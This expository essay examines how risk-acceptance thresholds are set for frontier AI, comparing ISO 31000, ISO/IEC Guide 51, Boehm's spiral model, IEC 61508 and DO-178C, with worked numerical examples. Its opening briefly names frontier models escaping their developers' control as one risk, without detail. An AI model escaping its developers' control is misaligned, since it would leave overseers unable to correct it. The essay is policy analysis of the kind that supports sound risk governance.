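# Risk-Driven Development Processes and the Setting of AI Safety Thresholds

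## Risk assessment, acceptable risk and the kinds of threshold

Risk management is the process of identifying the harm an organisation's activities could cause, judging how likely and how serious that harm is, and acting on that judgement. Engineers and regulators have long applied it to aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical devices. More recently, AI developers have applied it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which could help criminals attack computer networks, help terrorists acquire biological weapons, or escape their developers' control.

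In a risk-driven process, a team chooses what to do next based on the risks it finds. Barry Boehm's spiral model of software development is the classic example. The process determines the team's tasks and their order, but not how much risk the team may accept at the end, and those who write AI safety rules have often left that open. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which they would treat severe risks as intolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that the commitment let each company define its thresholds by model capability, estimated risk, safeguards or other factors. This left a specification gap, which is a decision that a rule requires someone to make without fixing the outcome.

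### The steps of ISO 31000

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, describes the process in *Risk management* (2018), usually known as ISO 31000. Its guidelines are meant for any organisation and any type of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same sequence of steps to survey practice in AI. For example, a developer might follow this process before releasing a model that is good at writing software, and therefore possibly good at breaking into it.

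The developer starts by defining the scope, context and criteria. The scope is the activity being assessed, such as offering a particular model through a particular interface over the coming year. The context includes the laws, competitors, contracts and staff that affect this activity. ISO (2018) asks the organisation itself to set the criteria by specifying how much risk, and of what type, it may take in view of its objectives. These criteria include the acceptance criterion, the rule for deciding whether the developer may accept the residual risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

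The next step is to identify the risks and list them. For example, a criminal group might use the model to find unpatched flaws, a thief might copy the model and remove its safeguards, or the model might damage a customer's systems by mistake. ISO says the list should include risks whose sources the organisation does not control. This matters for AI because most attackers will have no connection to the developer.

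In the analysis step, the developer estimates the likelihood and consequences of each item on the list, accounts for the controls it already has, and records how confident it is. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and suggests combining several techniques. Frontier AI presents this problem. Ziosi and colleagues observe that analysts have no relevant historical data for loss of control over a model.

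Evaluation means comparing the results of the analysis with the criteria from the first step. The developer may then decide to do nothing further, consider treating the risk, analyse it more, keep its existing controls, or reconsider its objectives.

To treat a risk, the developer picks a measure, puts it in place, checks whether it worked, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer repeats these steps. The developer can remove the source of the risk, make the harm less likely or less serious, share the risk through contracts or insurance, make an informed decision to keep the risk, drop the activity, or take on more risk to pursue an opportunity.

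The developer therefore needs the acceptance criterion to complete both the evaluation and each round of risk treatment. Suppose the analysis yields a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that someone uses the model in a severe attack. The developer cannot decide whether to proceed from that estimate alone, and refining it to, say, 1 in 1,200 would not change this. Someone must also judge how much risk the developer is willing to impose, so that the estimate can be compared with that level.

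ISO wants that judgement made at the start, but it also calls the criteria dynamic and tells organisations to amend them if necessary. There can be good reasons to amend them, because people learn things during an assessment, but this freedom also lets a firm change the criteria when it dislikes the result. Koessler and colleagues argue for committing in advance because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. They also say that a fixed threshold gives companies an incentive to produce a lower estimate. Some boards avoid defining criteria at all. CAUL OER Collective's *Risk assessment process*, a chapter of an Australian open textbook, describes directors who hesitate to do so because critics could later accuse them of having been willing to accept a given level of harm to people.

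A firm may also run out of treatments while the risk is still too high. In that case, ISO tells the firm to record the risk and keep it under review, but does not say that the activity must stop.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and notes that the effect can be positive, negative or both. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define risk differently in *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which they wrote for people who draft safety standards. There, risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

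ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives. Suppose a developer's objectives are growth, an early launch and staying within the law. Launching three months late is then a risk. An attack by a user of the model on a hospital abroad is also a risk, but only to the extent that lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity would set back the developer's objectives. If nobody could trace the attack to the model, it might barely count. Under Guide 51, the harm to the hospital counts in full and the late launch does not count. Two competent analysts using different definitions could therefore rank the same events in opposite order.

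Insurance illustrates the difference between ISO 31000 and Guide 51. A developer that insures itself against claims has reduced its risk in the ISO 31000 sense, but the hospital's patients are as exposed as before. Ziosi and colleagues give Guide 51 priority for frontier AI and exclude measures, such as insurance, that do not themselves reduce harm.

ISO 31000 lets a developer name public safety among its objectives and asks organisations to consider their obligations and the views of stakeholders, but each organisation decides how much weight those views get. The first edition, published in 2009, was more explicit. It described risk criteria as based on organisational objectives and said it was not intended to promote uniformity between organisations. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), which includes a marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows that both passages were later cut. The current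 text still asks for criteria that reflect the organisation's own values, objectives and resources.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values rather than the firm's. Tolerable risk can depend on those values, a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as cost effectiveness. The guide gives no figure for tolerable risk and no method of weighing these considerations against one another. Under the guide, either the committee that drafts a product standard or the manufacturer that uses it must carry out the risk assessment. Existing AI standards mostly address narrow systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues, so the developer of a frontier model usually has to do the assessment and decide what society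 would tolerate.

### Requirements on process and requirements on outcome

An instruction to carry out the steps above is a requirement on process. An inspector can check it by asking for the list of risks, the analysis, the criteria and the signatures. A requirement on outcome limits the risk itself, whatever steps the organisation took. Koessler and colleagues cite an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A manufacturer with complete records but a failure rate of one in a million per flight-hour would exceed the limit by a factor of a thousand.

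In practice, outcome and process requirements overlap. A billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so nobody can confirm the figure by observing a prototype. Engineers have to argue for it from analysis and from tests of parts, so anyone checking the outcome ends up checking a process as well. The outcome requirement adds a fixed number that the engineers must show the design meets.

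ISO 31000 is guidance and sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. ISO states that organisations cannot use it for certification, so a company that claims to follow it is describing its own conduct without a certificate to support the claim.

### Scope, capability and risk thresholds

Writers on AI policy use the word "threshold" for limits that do quite different jobs.

A scope threshold determines whom a rule covers. The European Union's AI Act sets one based on the amount of computation used in training. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the rule, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) is presumed to pose systemic risk. Exceeding the threshold does not in itself prohibit the model, but its provider takes on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious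 incidents. Computation is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. A model below the threshold is not necessarily safe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats computation as most useful for a first sorting of models, because better data or a new design can make a model more capable without extra computation. Koessler and colleagues advise against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

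A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. A model reached the "High" level for cyber risk if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. This kind of threshold is attractive because testers can examine a model for the ability. But the risk also depends on who has access to the model, how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets defend themselves. The same model could do far more damage if anyone could download and modify it than if only vetted customers could use it.

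A risk threshold, such as the aviation figure, limits either the likelihood and severity of harm or the expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. A drawback of using expected harm alone is that a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and the certain death of one person have the same expected toll, though many people would not treat them alike. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators concerned with fatalities more commonly set several pairs of likelihood and severity. They offer a template for AI, without values for X and Y, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

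Company labels for thresholds can be misleading. In 2023 OpenAI called its capability levels "risk thresholds", although it had not defined them by likelihood and severity of harm. Developers rely on capabilities partly because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Under that scheme, someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can justify where a capability threshold is set. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether the capability thresholds then in use kept risk to an acceptable level. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier developers still mostly expressed acceptance criteria as capability thresholds, which capture the possibility of harm better than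 its likelihood.

### Two developers with the same estimate

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models. Both define a severe incident as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage, the scale that legislators in California and New York use to define catastrophic risk. Both follow the ISO 31000 steps carefully, identify the same dangers, apply the same safeguards and arrive at the same residual risk, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe incident per year.

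Alder wrote down at the start that it would accept a yearly chance of up to 1 in 100. It estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000, so it keeps the risk by informed decision, records its reasons and releases the model. Birch had set its limit at 1 in 10,000. Its estimate is also 1 in 1,000, and it can find no further safeguard that would bring the risk within its limit, so it decides not to release. ISO lists both courses among the options for treating risk, so both developers have complied.

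Alder still complies with ISO even if the people living with the risk find 1 in 100 outrageous. ISO asks it to consider stakeholders' views, not to adopt them, so Alder can consult them, disagree and record its disagreement. If a regulator had imposed a limit of 1 in 10,000, Alder would be in breach however good its records were, and Birch's decision would no longer depend on corporate temperament.

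The combined risk also grows with the number of firms that reason as Alder does. If twenty developers each release a model with the same 1 in 1,000 yearly risk, and the risks are independent and constant, the chance of at least one severe incident is about 2 per cent in a year and about 18 per cent over ten years. Each firm may stay well within its own criterion throughout, because none was asked to judge the total.

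Alder's records show an outsider that somebody looked for dangers, made an estimate and compared it with a rule written beforehand. If Alder publishes the rule, others can dispute it. It is harder to say whether the records give good reason to think the model is safe, because Birch's records contain the same analysis and led to the opposite decision. If developers can comply and still make opposite decisions about release on the same evidence, it is unclear what, if anything, compliance shows about safety.

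## How the spiral model decides what to do next and when to stop

ISO 31000 lists steps for managing risk, but Alder and Birch each had to supply their own limit. The spiral model of software development also includes a rule for how long a team should keep working on a problem. Boehm first published the model in 1986 and presented it to a wide readership in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (1988). He was then chief scientist of the defence division of TRW, an American aerospace contractor, and was writing about projects that ran late, cost too much or produced unusable software. The paper barely mentions harm to outsiders. His rule still matters here because if a team could work out from the risks alone when it has done enough, nobody would need to choose an acceptable level of risk beforehand.

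### Process models and methods

Boehm defines a process model as one that puts the stages of a project in order and sets the transition criteria for moving between them. These criteria cover when the current stage is complete, how to choose the next one and what must be in place before it starts. He summarizes this as two questions: "What shall we do next?" and "How long shall we continue to do it?"

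A method, by contrast, guides the work within a stage, such as how to divide a program into functions or diagram its data. A team can follow an excellent method and still fail because it does things in the wrong order, and Boehm thought many projects had failed this way.

He had several older process models in mind. In the earliest days of software, programmers wrote some code and then fixed it, until the code was so tangled that each further fix was very expensive. The waterfall model, which became influential after 1970, put requirements, design, coding and testing in sequence, and teams had to complete a full document before leaving each of the early stages. That worked well for compilers and secure operating systems. For interactive programs, it led teams to write elaborate specifications of screens they did not yet understand, and then to build large quantities of unusable code. Under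 evolutionary development, a team releases an early version and lets users' experience guide the next. Some of those teams wrote a lot of hard-to-change code before thinking about the overall design.

In Boehm's alternative, the spiral model, the particular project's risks determine the order of work. The team chooses its next task based on what could still go wrong, whereas a waterfall team moves on when it has finished the current document.

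### One cycle of the spiral

At the start of a cycle, the team writes down its objectives, such as speed or ease of use, for the part of the product it is working on. It lists the ways it could build that part, which might include two different designs, reusing old code or buying a finished product. It also lists the constraints, such as cost, schedule and compatibility with other systems.

The team then checks the alternatives against the objectives and constraints, which usually reveals uncertainties. If an uncertainty is a significant source of risk, the team looks for a cost-effective way to resolve it, such as building a prototype, running a simulation, sending users a questionnaire or checking a supplier's references.

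The next step depends on the remaining risks. If the main danger is that users will dislike the interface, the team builds a more detailed prototype. If earlier prototypes have settled that question and the main danger is now that the parts won't work together, the team writes specifications and carries on much as a waterfall team would. The team considers the other options each time but does not have to use them, so two projects can both follow the spiral model and go through quite different steps.

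Each cycle ends with a review by the main people and organisations concerned with the product. They look at everything the team produced during the cycle and at the plan and resources for the next one, with the aim that all of them commit to the next phase. The review may be one programmer walking through the design of a small component, or a meeting of the developer, customer, users and maintainers about a major set of requirements.

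Boehm drew the process as a spiral. The angle shows progress through the current cycle, and the distance from the centre shows how much the project has spent so far.

A project begins with the hypothesis that software could improve some operation, and the organisation ends the project early if the hypothesis fails. In Boehm's two examples, it fails because delays make the product miss its market or because a better commercial product appears. If the project is not ended early, the team installs the software and observes whether the operation improves. Boehm's examples concern only whether the product is still worth having, so neither would stop a profitable product that endangered people outside the project.

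In *A Process Programmer Looks at the Spiral Model*, Osterweil (2011) rewrote the model in a formal language for describing processes, which required him to specify exactly what happens at each point. In his version, the review is a condition that the team checks at the end of each cycle. Development ends if the work passes; otherwise the team begins another cycle, building on everything it has learned. He considers the review as important as the iterator that controls a loop in a computer program. His abstract version sets no pass mark, however. It leaves the content of the review to later versions, and Osterweil points to Boehm's later work for guidance.

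### The TRW Software Productivity System

TRW used the spiral model to build its Software Productivity System, a package of software tools, computers and office arrangements for its own programmers. The first two rounds show how TRW put numbers on a vague objective.

Round 0 was a feasibility study. Five people worked on it part-time for two or three months, about two person-months in total. They aimed to "significantly increase" productivity at reasonable cost, within the constraints of TRW, a company that did a lot of classified government work. They considered reorganising projects, changing staff incentives, buying better tools and improving the offices. The risks were that TRW would spend a lot and gain little, or that the most powerful improvements would clash with the company's culture. To assess these risks, the group interviewed programmers and managers, used a cost model to see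 which factors mattered most, and studied past TRW projects that had been unusually productive.

The group concluded that a mix of measures could double productivity in five years. It also ruled out putting everyone on one large computer, because TRW had to support projects with different security classifications. TRW agreed to fund a second round of 12 person-months.

In Round 1, the objective was to double software productivity in five years, with an investment of $10,000 per person. The risks also became more specific than Round 0's worry that improvements might cost more than was reasonable. The team could now ask whether TRW's own local network would perform well enough within that budget, and test this by benchmarking a prototype that another project was developing. The round produced a plan for private offices, personal terminals and shared minicomputers, and left the choice of operating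 system for later. TRW also committed an upcoming project of 100 people to using the system.

So people supplied the numbers between the rounds. The Round 0 group estimated that TRW could achieve a factor of two, and that estimate became the goal. Boehm reports the $10,000 limit without deriving it. Basing a target on what seems achievable is sensible for a productivity programme, but it would be a poor way to set an acceptance criterion for a dangerous product. A developer that set its limit at the lowest risk it could achieve would always meet that limit, however high the risk was.

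By 1988, more than 25 projects had used all or part of the system. Every project that used it fully was at least 50 per cent more productive than a cost model predicted it would have been with traditional methods, and most were twice as productive. These results are encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the account comes from the company's own chief scientist.

TRW also misjudged the size of an important risk. In Round 2, the team examined how well the Unix operating system would perform and whether TRW could get support for it, and chose Unix for the central computers. Although the team followed the process, including a survey of organisations that used Unix, it underestimated how many projects would reject a Unix-based system because their own products ran on something else. Many did, partly because of constraints from their customers, and TRW's projects used the system less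 than the company had expected.

### Difficulties with the 1988 model

Boehm acknowledged the model's weaknesses. The most serious for anyone using it to assure safety is that it relies on the skill of the people assessing the risks.

He illustrates the problem with specifications. For one of the TRW tools, which traced each requirement to the code that met it, the team varied the level of detail according to risk. It worked out the "undo" options in full, because a mistake there would be serious. It specified the basic commands in less detail and left most of the help messages for later. A team that was inexperienced, or had bid too low, could also produce an uneven specification, but it would describe at length the parts it understood and say little about the risky ones. Unless experienced people reviewed the document with insight, the project would appear to be making progress while it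 was "actually heading for disaster".

The waterfall approach offers some protection, because every part of the specification must reach the same level of detail, and even an inexperienced reviewer can check some of that. Boehm replies that this wastes the time of the few experts, who have to search for the critical issues in a mass of routine detail. He adds that a team can hide a serious problem in a complete document by referring to impressive technology that nobody on the project understands well. He is probably right about both, but under either approach, an outsider who wants to rely on the result still needs to know whether competent people looked in the right places.

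The spiral model was also difficult to use under contract. A company developing software for itself can put off decisions and change its level of effort as it learns. A customer buying software from another organisation finds it harder to allow the developer that freedom without losing accountability and control, and it is hard to write a contract for something nobody has yet specified. A regulator that wants to hold a developer to a promise is in a similar position to the customer.

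Boehm also thought the steps needed more detail, including better definitions of milestones and reviews, and checklists of likely risks. His list of the ten main risks to software projects includes staff shortages, unrealistic schedules, the wrong user interface and continual changes to the requirements. All ten are threats to the project, so a team could work through the list carefully and still miss every way its product might harm people outside the project.

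### Risk exposure

To compare risks, a team needs some measure of their size. Boehm (1991), in *Software Risk Management*, uses risk exposure, which is the probability of an unsatisfactory outcome multiplied by the loss if it happens:

risk exposure = probability of loss × size of loss

This is the same calculation as expected harm for a single event, except that the loss may be anything that matters to the project, including money and time.

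His worked example is the software for a satellite experiment that investors have put $20 million into. The experimenters know their science but are casual about programming, and the satellite's manager estimates a 40 per cent chance that their software contains an error that would destroy the experiment, so the exposure is $8 million. The manager could persuade the team to use better development methods, which would cost nothing extra and cut the probability to 10 per cent, leaving an exposure of $2 million. Or the manager could pay an independent contractor $500,000 to check the software, which would cut the probability to 4 per cent and the exposure to $0.8 million. With the contractor's fee, the total is $1.3 million, so the contractor is the better choice on these figures.

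Boehm then varies the inputs to see when the answer would change. If the contractor charged more than $1.2 million, or if the experimenters could get the probability of error below 6.5 per cent by themselves, helping the experimenters would be better. These thresholds are useful when the estimates are rough, because the manager may only need to know whether the true value is above or below them.

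The calculation ranks the manager's options, but even the best one has a 4 per cent chance of losing the whole experiment. The investors might accept that risk. If the same error could make the satellite fall on a town, a 4 per cent chance would be unacceptable, even though the alternative was 10 per cent. The manager would need an acceptance criterion to rule out both options.

Boehm accepts that the inputs are often subjective and come from asking several experts. Where a full analysis would cost too much, he suggests scoring the probability and the loss from 0 to 10 and multiplying the scores. In the satellite project, software that reported an unsafe condition as safe scored 5 for probability and 9 for loss, giving 45, while a poor user interface came to 30. The scores help a team decide which problem to tackle first, but a score of 45 is not an amount of risk, so a team can't compare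 it with a limit such as one severe incident in 10,000 years.

The definition also does not settle whose loss to include. Boehm refers to the loss to "the parties affected", a phrase broad enough to cover anyone. He then lists the participants in a project as customers, developers, users and maintainers, and describes what each finds unsatisfactory. Customers and developers dislike overspending and delay, users dislike unreliable products, and maintainers dislike poor-quality code. The list does not include people who have nothing to do with the project.

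### Invariants, look-alikes and milestones

By the end of the 1990s, many organisations said they used the spiral model, but some were following a different process. In *Spiral Development*, Boehm (2000) tried to settle which processes count as spiral. He defined risks as events or situations that could make a project fail to meet its goals, which is close to the ISO 31000 definition based on an organisation's objectives. He also listed six invariants, properties that every genuine spiral process has, and described the "hazardous spiral look-alikes" that lack one or more of them.

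| Invariant | Look-alikes that violate it |
|---|---|
| Work out the operating concept, requirements, plans, design and key code together | A series of small waterfalls, used where the requirements are still uncertain or risky |
| In every cycle, consider stakeholders' objectives and constraints, the alternatives and the risks, then review and commit | Phases that leave out key stakeholders |
| Use risk to decide how much effort each activity gets | Step-by-step development that ignores risk, or a flawless plan with no commitment to managing the risks in it |
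| Use risk to decide how much detail each document or product needs | Complete specifications for screens, bought-in components or decisions that the team should defer |
| Manage commitments through three milestones | Evolutionary development without an architecture for the system's whole life |
| Attend to the whole system and its life cycle | Design methods that treat software as pure logic and ignore cost and performance |

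The case for working things out together comes from an information system that TRW agreed to build for a large government organisation in the early 1980s. The contract required the system to respond in less than one second. After the project produced two thousand pages of requirements, the designers found that only a highly customised system with more than 25 minicomputers could meet this limit, and that it would cost nearly $100 million. The customer and TRW then built a prototype and found that a four-second response time would satisfy users 90 per cent of the time. A system with that response time would cost $30 million.

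This is a good argument against fixing a number before anyone has studied it, and it is in tension with the advice of Koessler and colleagues to commit to risk thresholds in advance. But the users were the ones who would have to wait the extra three seconds, and the prototype let them judge whether they minded. Relaxing a safety limit is different if the people who would bear the extra risk can't try it first and judge for themselves. A team can also revise a response time after trying it out, while a limit on rare disasters may have to be in force before there is any experience to learn from.

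The flawless plan in the table is the look-alike that should worry a regulator most. A firm could identify every risk and write a sensible response to each, but never carry the responses out. Anyone who inspected only the plan would think the project was exemplary.

Boehm says a major difficulty with the original model was its lack of intermediate milestones where people could check progress and commit themselves. The 2000 version therefore has three, which he calls anchor points. At the first two, the main stakeholders review the operating concept, prototype results, requirements, architecture, plan and feasibility rationale. The feasibility rationale is an argument that the proposed system will do what the other documents promise within the budget and schedule.

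At the first milestone, Life Cycle Objectives, the stakeholders check that at least one architecture makes business sense. At Life Cycle Architecture, they commit to a single detailed design, and the project must have eliminated its significant risks or have "an acceptable risk-management plan" for them. At Initial Operational Capability, users get their first working system, so the team must have prepared the software, the site and the users. Boehm compares the three milestones to getting engaged, getting married and having a first child.

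The milestones let an organisation increase its commitment gradually. Boehm compares this to stud poker, in which a player pays a little to see some cards and can fold before the bets become large. A project that fails its first review has cost the organisation much less than one that fails after years of construction.

Boehm's later milestones give a reviewer better grounds for stopping a project than the 1988 paper did. A team with no feasible architecture should not pass, however complete its paperwork. But a team may pass the architecture milestone with major risks unresolved if it has an acceptable plan for them, and Boehm does not say how much residual risk would make a plan unacceptable. Stage reviews at AI laboratories have the same problem when nobody has set that level in advance.

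### Working out when to stop testing

The invariant on effort is Boehm's answer to how long to continue. In 1988 he argued that the right amount of testing, planning or analysis depends on the risk of not doing enough. In 2000 he turned this into a calculation. A firm deciding when to ship a product faces a loss of profit from defects, which falls as it tests, and from delay, which rises as competitors enter the market. It should add the two exposures and stop testing when the total is lowest.

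Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a firm has finished a product and expects to lose $8 million from defects if it ships today. Each week of testing halves that expected loss. Each week of delay costs the firm $0.8 million in lost sales. After *t* weeks, its total expected loss in millions of dollars is

8 × (1/2)<sup>*t*</sup> + 0.8*t*

Suppose defects would also harm people who have no dealings with the firm, such as those whose data a thief could steal through a flaw in the product. Their expected loss starts at $24 million and also halves each week, and the firm would not have to compensate them. The table gives all figures in millions of dollars.

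| Weeks of testing | Firm's loss from defects | Firm's loss from delay | Firm's total | Third parties' loss | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 | 24.00 | 32.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 4.80 | 12.00 | 16.80 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 3.60 | 6.00 | 9.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.40 | **3.40** | 3.00 | 6.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3.20 | 3.70 | 1.50 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 0.75 | **5.00** |
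| 6 | 0.125 | 4.80 | 4.925 | 0.375 | 5.30 |

If the firm counts only its own losses, it should ship after three weeks. A fourth week would save it $0.5 million in defects but cost it $0.8 million in delay. Third parties would still face an expected loss of $3 million when it ships.

If the firm counts everyone's losses, it should test for five weeks. The fifth week reduces the combined loss from defects by $1 million, which is more than the $0.8 million cost of delay, and a sixth week would reduce it by only $0.5 million. The two extra weeks make the firm $0.85 million worse off and third parties $2.25 million better off. The rule and the product are the same in both cases, and the answer changes because the losses of different people are counted. Boehm's own example counts only the firm's lost profits.

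Even when the rule counts third parties' losses, it shows only that a further week of testing would cost more than it saved, not that the result is acceptable. After five weeks, third parties still face an expected loss of $0.75 million, and they might reasonably object that they never agreed to bear it for a product they do not use.

The amount of risk left over also depends on the cost of delay. Suppose a competitor is about to launch, so each week of delay now costs the firm $3 million. The total, counting everyone's losses, is then lowest at week 3, when third parties face an expected loss of $3 million. The rule now leaves them with four times as much risk as before because the market has become more competitive, even though the product and the testers' skill have not changed.

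If a regulator set a fixed limit of $0.1 million on the expected loss to third parties, the firm would have to test for eight weeks whatever its competitors did. That might be wasteful, since the last few weeks would cost far more than they saved. But someone would have chosen the limit openly, and others could argue about it.

Boehm notes that the best time to stop is much earlier for an internet start-up than for a safety-critical product such as a nuclear power plant. A nuclear operator has a great deal to lose from an accident, so it would test for a long time even if it considered only its own interests. The rule gives less protection when most of the harm would fall on other people. Boehm also notes that a firm needs a fair amount of past experience to estimate the two curves, and a firm with a new kind of product has little.

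### Whether stakeholder agreement fills the gap

Boehm's reply to much of this is that, in the spiral model, the firm is supposed to make the calculation with others. At the start of each cycle, all "success-critical stakeholders" must help review the risks and choose how to proceed, and at the end they must agree to continue. Their representatives should know their organisation's needs and have the authority to commit it. If everyone a product might harm had examined the remaining risk and accepted it, that would be a serious reason to call the risk acceptable, perhaps a better one than a regulator's number.

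The 2000 report gives this reply some support. It lists the general public among the stakeholders to identify at the first milestone, along with users, customers, developers and maintainers. In an extension called the WinWin spiral model, the team also looks for conditions under which some stakeholders would lose while others gained, and negotiates a solution that satisfies all of them.

The reply works well for people the project needs. Boehm describes a digital library project at the University of Southern California that chose a powerful image viewer which ran well only on Windows, although many of the library's users had Macintosh or Unix machines. The team expected versions for those machines soon, but they did not arrive, and the team dropped the viewer after wasting much effort. Boehm argues that a representative of the Macintosh or Unix users would have prevented this. Those users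 had some power over the outcome, because a library viewer they could not run would have been a partial failure.

A stranger harmed by the product has no such power. Boehm warns that excluding users or maintainers leads to win-lose situations, which generally turn into lose-lose ones. That is plausible when the parties must keep dealing with each other. But if nobody can trace an attack on a hospital to the software behind it, the project can succeed by every measure its stakeholders agreed on, and it is hard to see how the patients are critical to its success.

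Naming the general public as a stakeholder does not solve this. The team has to identify the public in its plan, but the public cannot send someone with authority to accept a risk on its behalf. Boehm also wants to prevent "overparticipation" by stakeholders from holding up progress, which is reasonable because a project that needed everyone's consent would never finish. But someone then has to decide who takes part and how much their objections count, and the people running the project are best placed to do so.

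Experience at the US Department of Defense suggests that even users are easy to leave out. In 2000, the department was rewriting its purchasing rules to encourage spiral development and helped to organise a workshop on how to do this. *Spiral Development and Evolutionary Acquisition* (Hansen, Foreman and colleagues, 2001) reports that teamwork among stakeholders emerged as an essential theme. Yet none of the roughly sixty attendees represented the organisations that would receive the systems. This is weak evidence about how development projects were run, because it comes from a workshop. Still, soldiers and their commanders are far easier to invite than the unknown victims of a future attack.

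A government could represent those people in a review, with the power to withhold agreement. Its officials would need a way to decide when the remaining risk was low enough for the project to continue, which the spiral model does not provide.

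## What following a process shows about safety

Regulators of aircraft and industrial plants often have a fixed limit on risk, which the spiral model lacks. But they can rarely measure whether software meets the limit, so they check how its developers worked instead. Other regulators set no limit and require firms to plan for their own risks. In both cases someone infers from the quality of the process that the result is safe, and there is now enough experience to test that inference.

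### From target failure rates to lists of techniques

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as a program that shuts down a chemical reactor when its pressure rises too high. Engineers who follow the standard first look for hazards by asking how each component could fail and what would happen if it did. Thomas (2017) gives the example of a valve, which may stick open or shut. The engineers then define safety functions to reduce the risk and decide how reliable each function has to be.

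Suppose the reactor's pressure rises to a dangerous level once a year, and the company will accept one explosion in 5,000 years. The shutdown program may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, and this one falls in SIL 3. The company or its regulator has to supply the figure of 5,000 years.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the ranges for each level and the failure-free running time that an annex to the standard gives as evidence for a continuously running function.

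| Level | Chance of failure each time the plant calls on the function | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function that runs continuously | Failure-free hours needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> to 10<sup>-2</sup> | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> | 30 million |
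| SIL 3 | 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> | 3 billion |

For mechanical parts, engineers have failure records from years of use and can calculate whether a design meets its target. Software fails because of mistakes in specifying or writing it that were there from the first day, not because it wears out. For software, IEC 61508 therefore lists design and testing techniques and grades each one at each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". For the company in the example, the target of one explosion in 5,000 years leads to a list of techniques for its programmers to use. A developer who uses more of the techniques can claim a higher "systematic capability", a rating with no failure rate attached. A SIL 3 function needs software with a rating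 of at least 3.

Aviation has its own software standard, DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011 to replace DO-178B of 1992. Engineers assign the software a level based on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Software is Level A if an error could bring down the aircraft, Level D if it could cause only minor trouble, and Level E if it would have no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. For example, they must check that the software's requirements satisfy the safety requirements of the whole system.

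DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for that software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours excluded software faults. An aircraft could therefore meet the limit on paper without anyone having estimated how often its software would fail.

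### Three billion hours without a failure

The obvious way to find a program's failure rate is to run it and count the failures. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is then

e<sup>−*λn*</sup>

A tester who sees no failures can reject any rate that would have made such a clean run unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5 per cent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *λ* gives

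*λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 per hour. To claim a rate below one in a billion per hour with the same confidence, the tester needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one copy of the program about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini don't think a requirement of one failure in a billion hours is unreasonable. They point out that this rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and that an aircraft has many critical systems.

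Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, estimated how long it would take, on average, to see one failure in testing. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. With one copy on test, it would take about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years, and they say the cost of such systems rarely allows testing more than ten copies.

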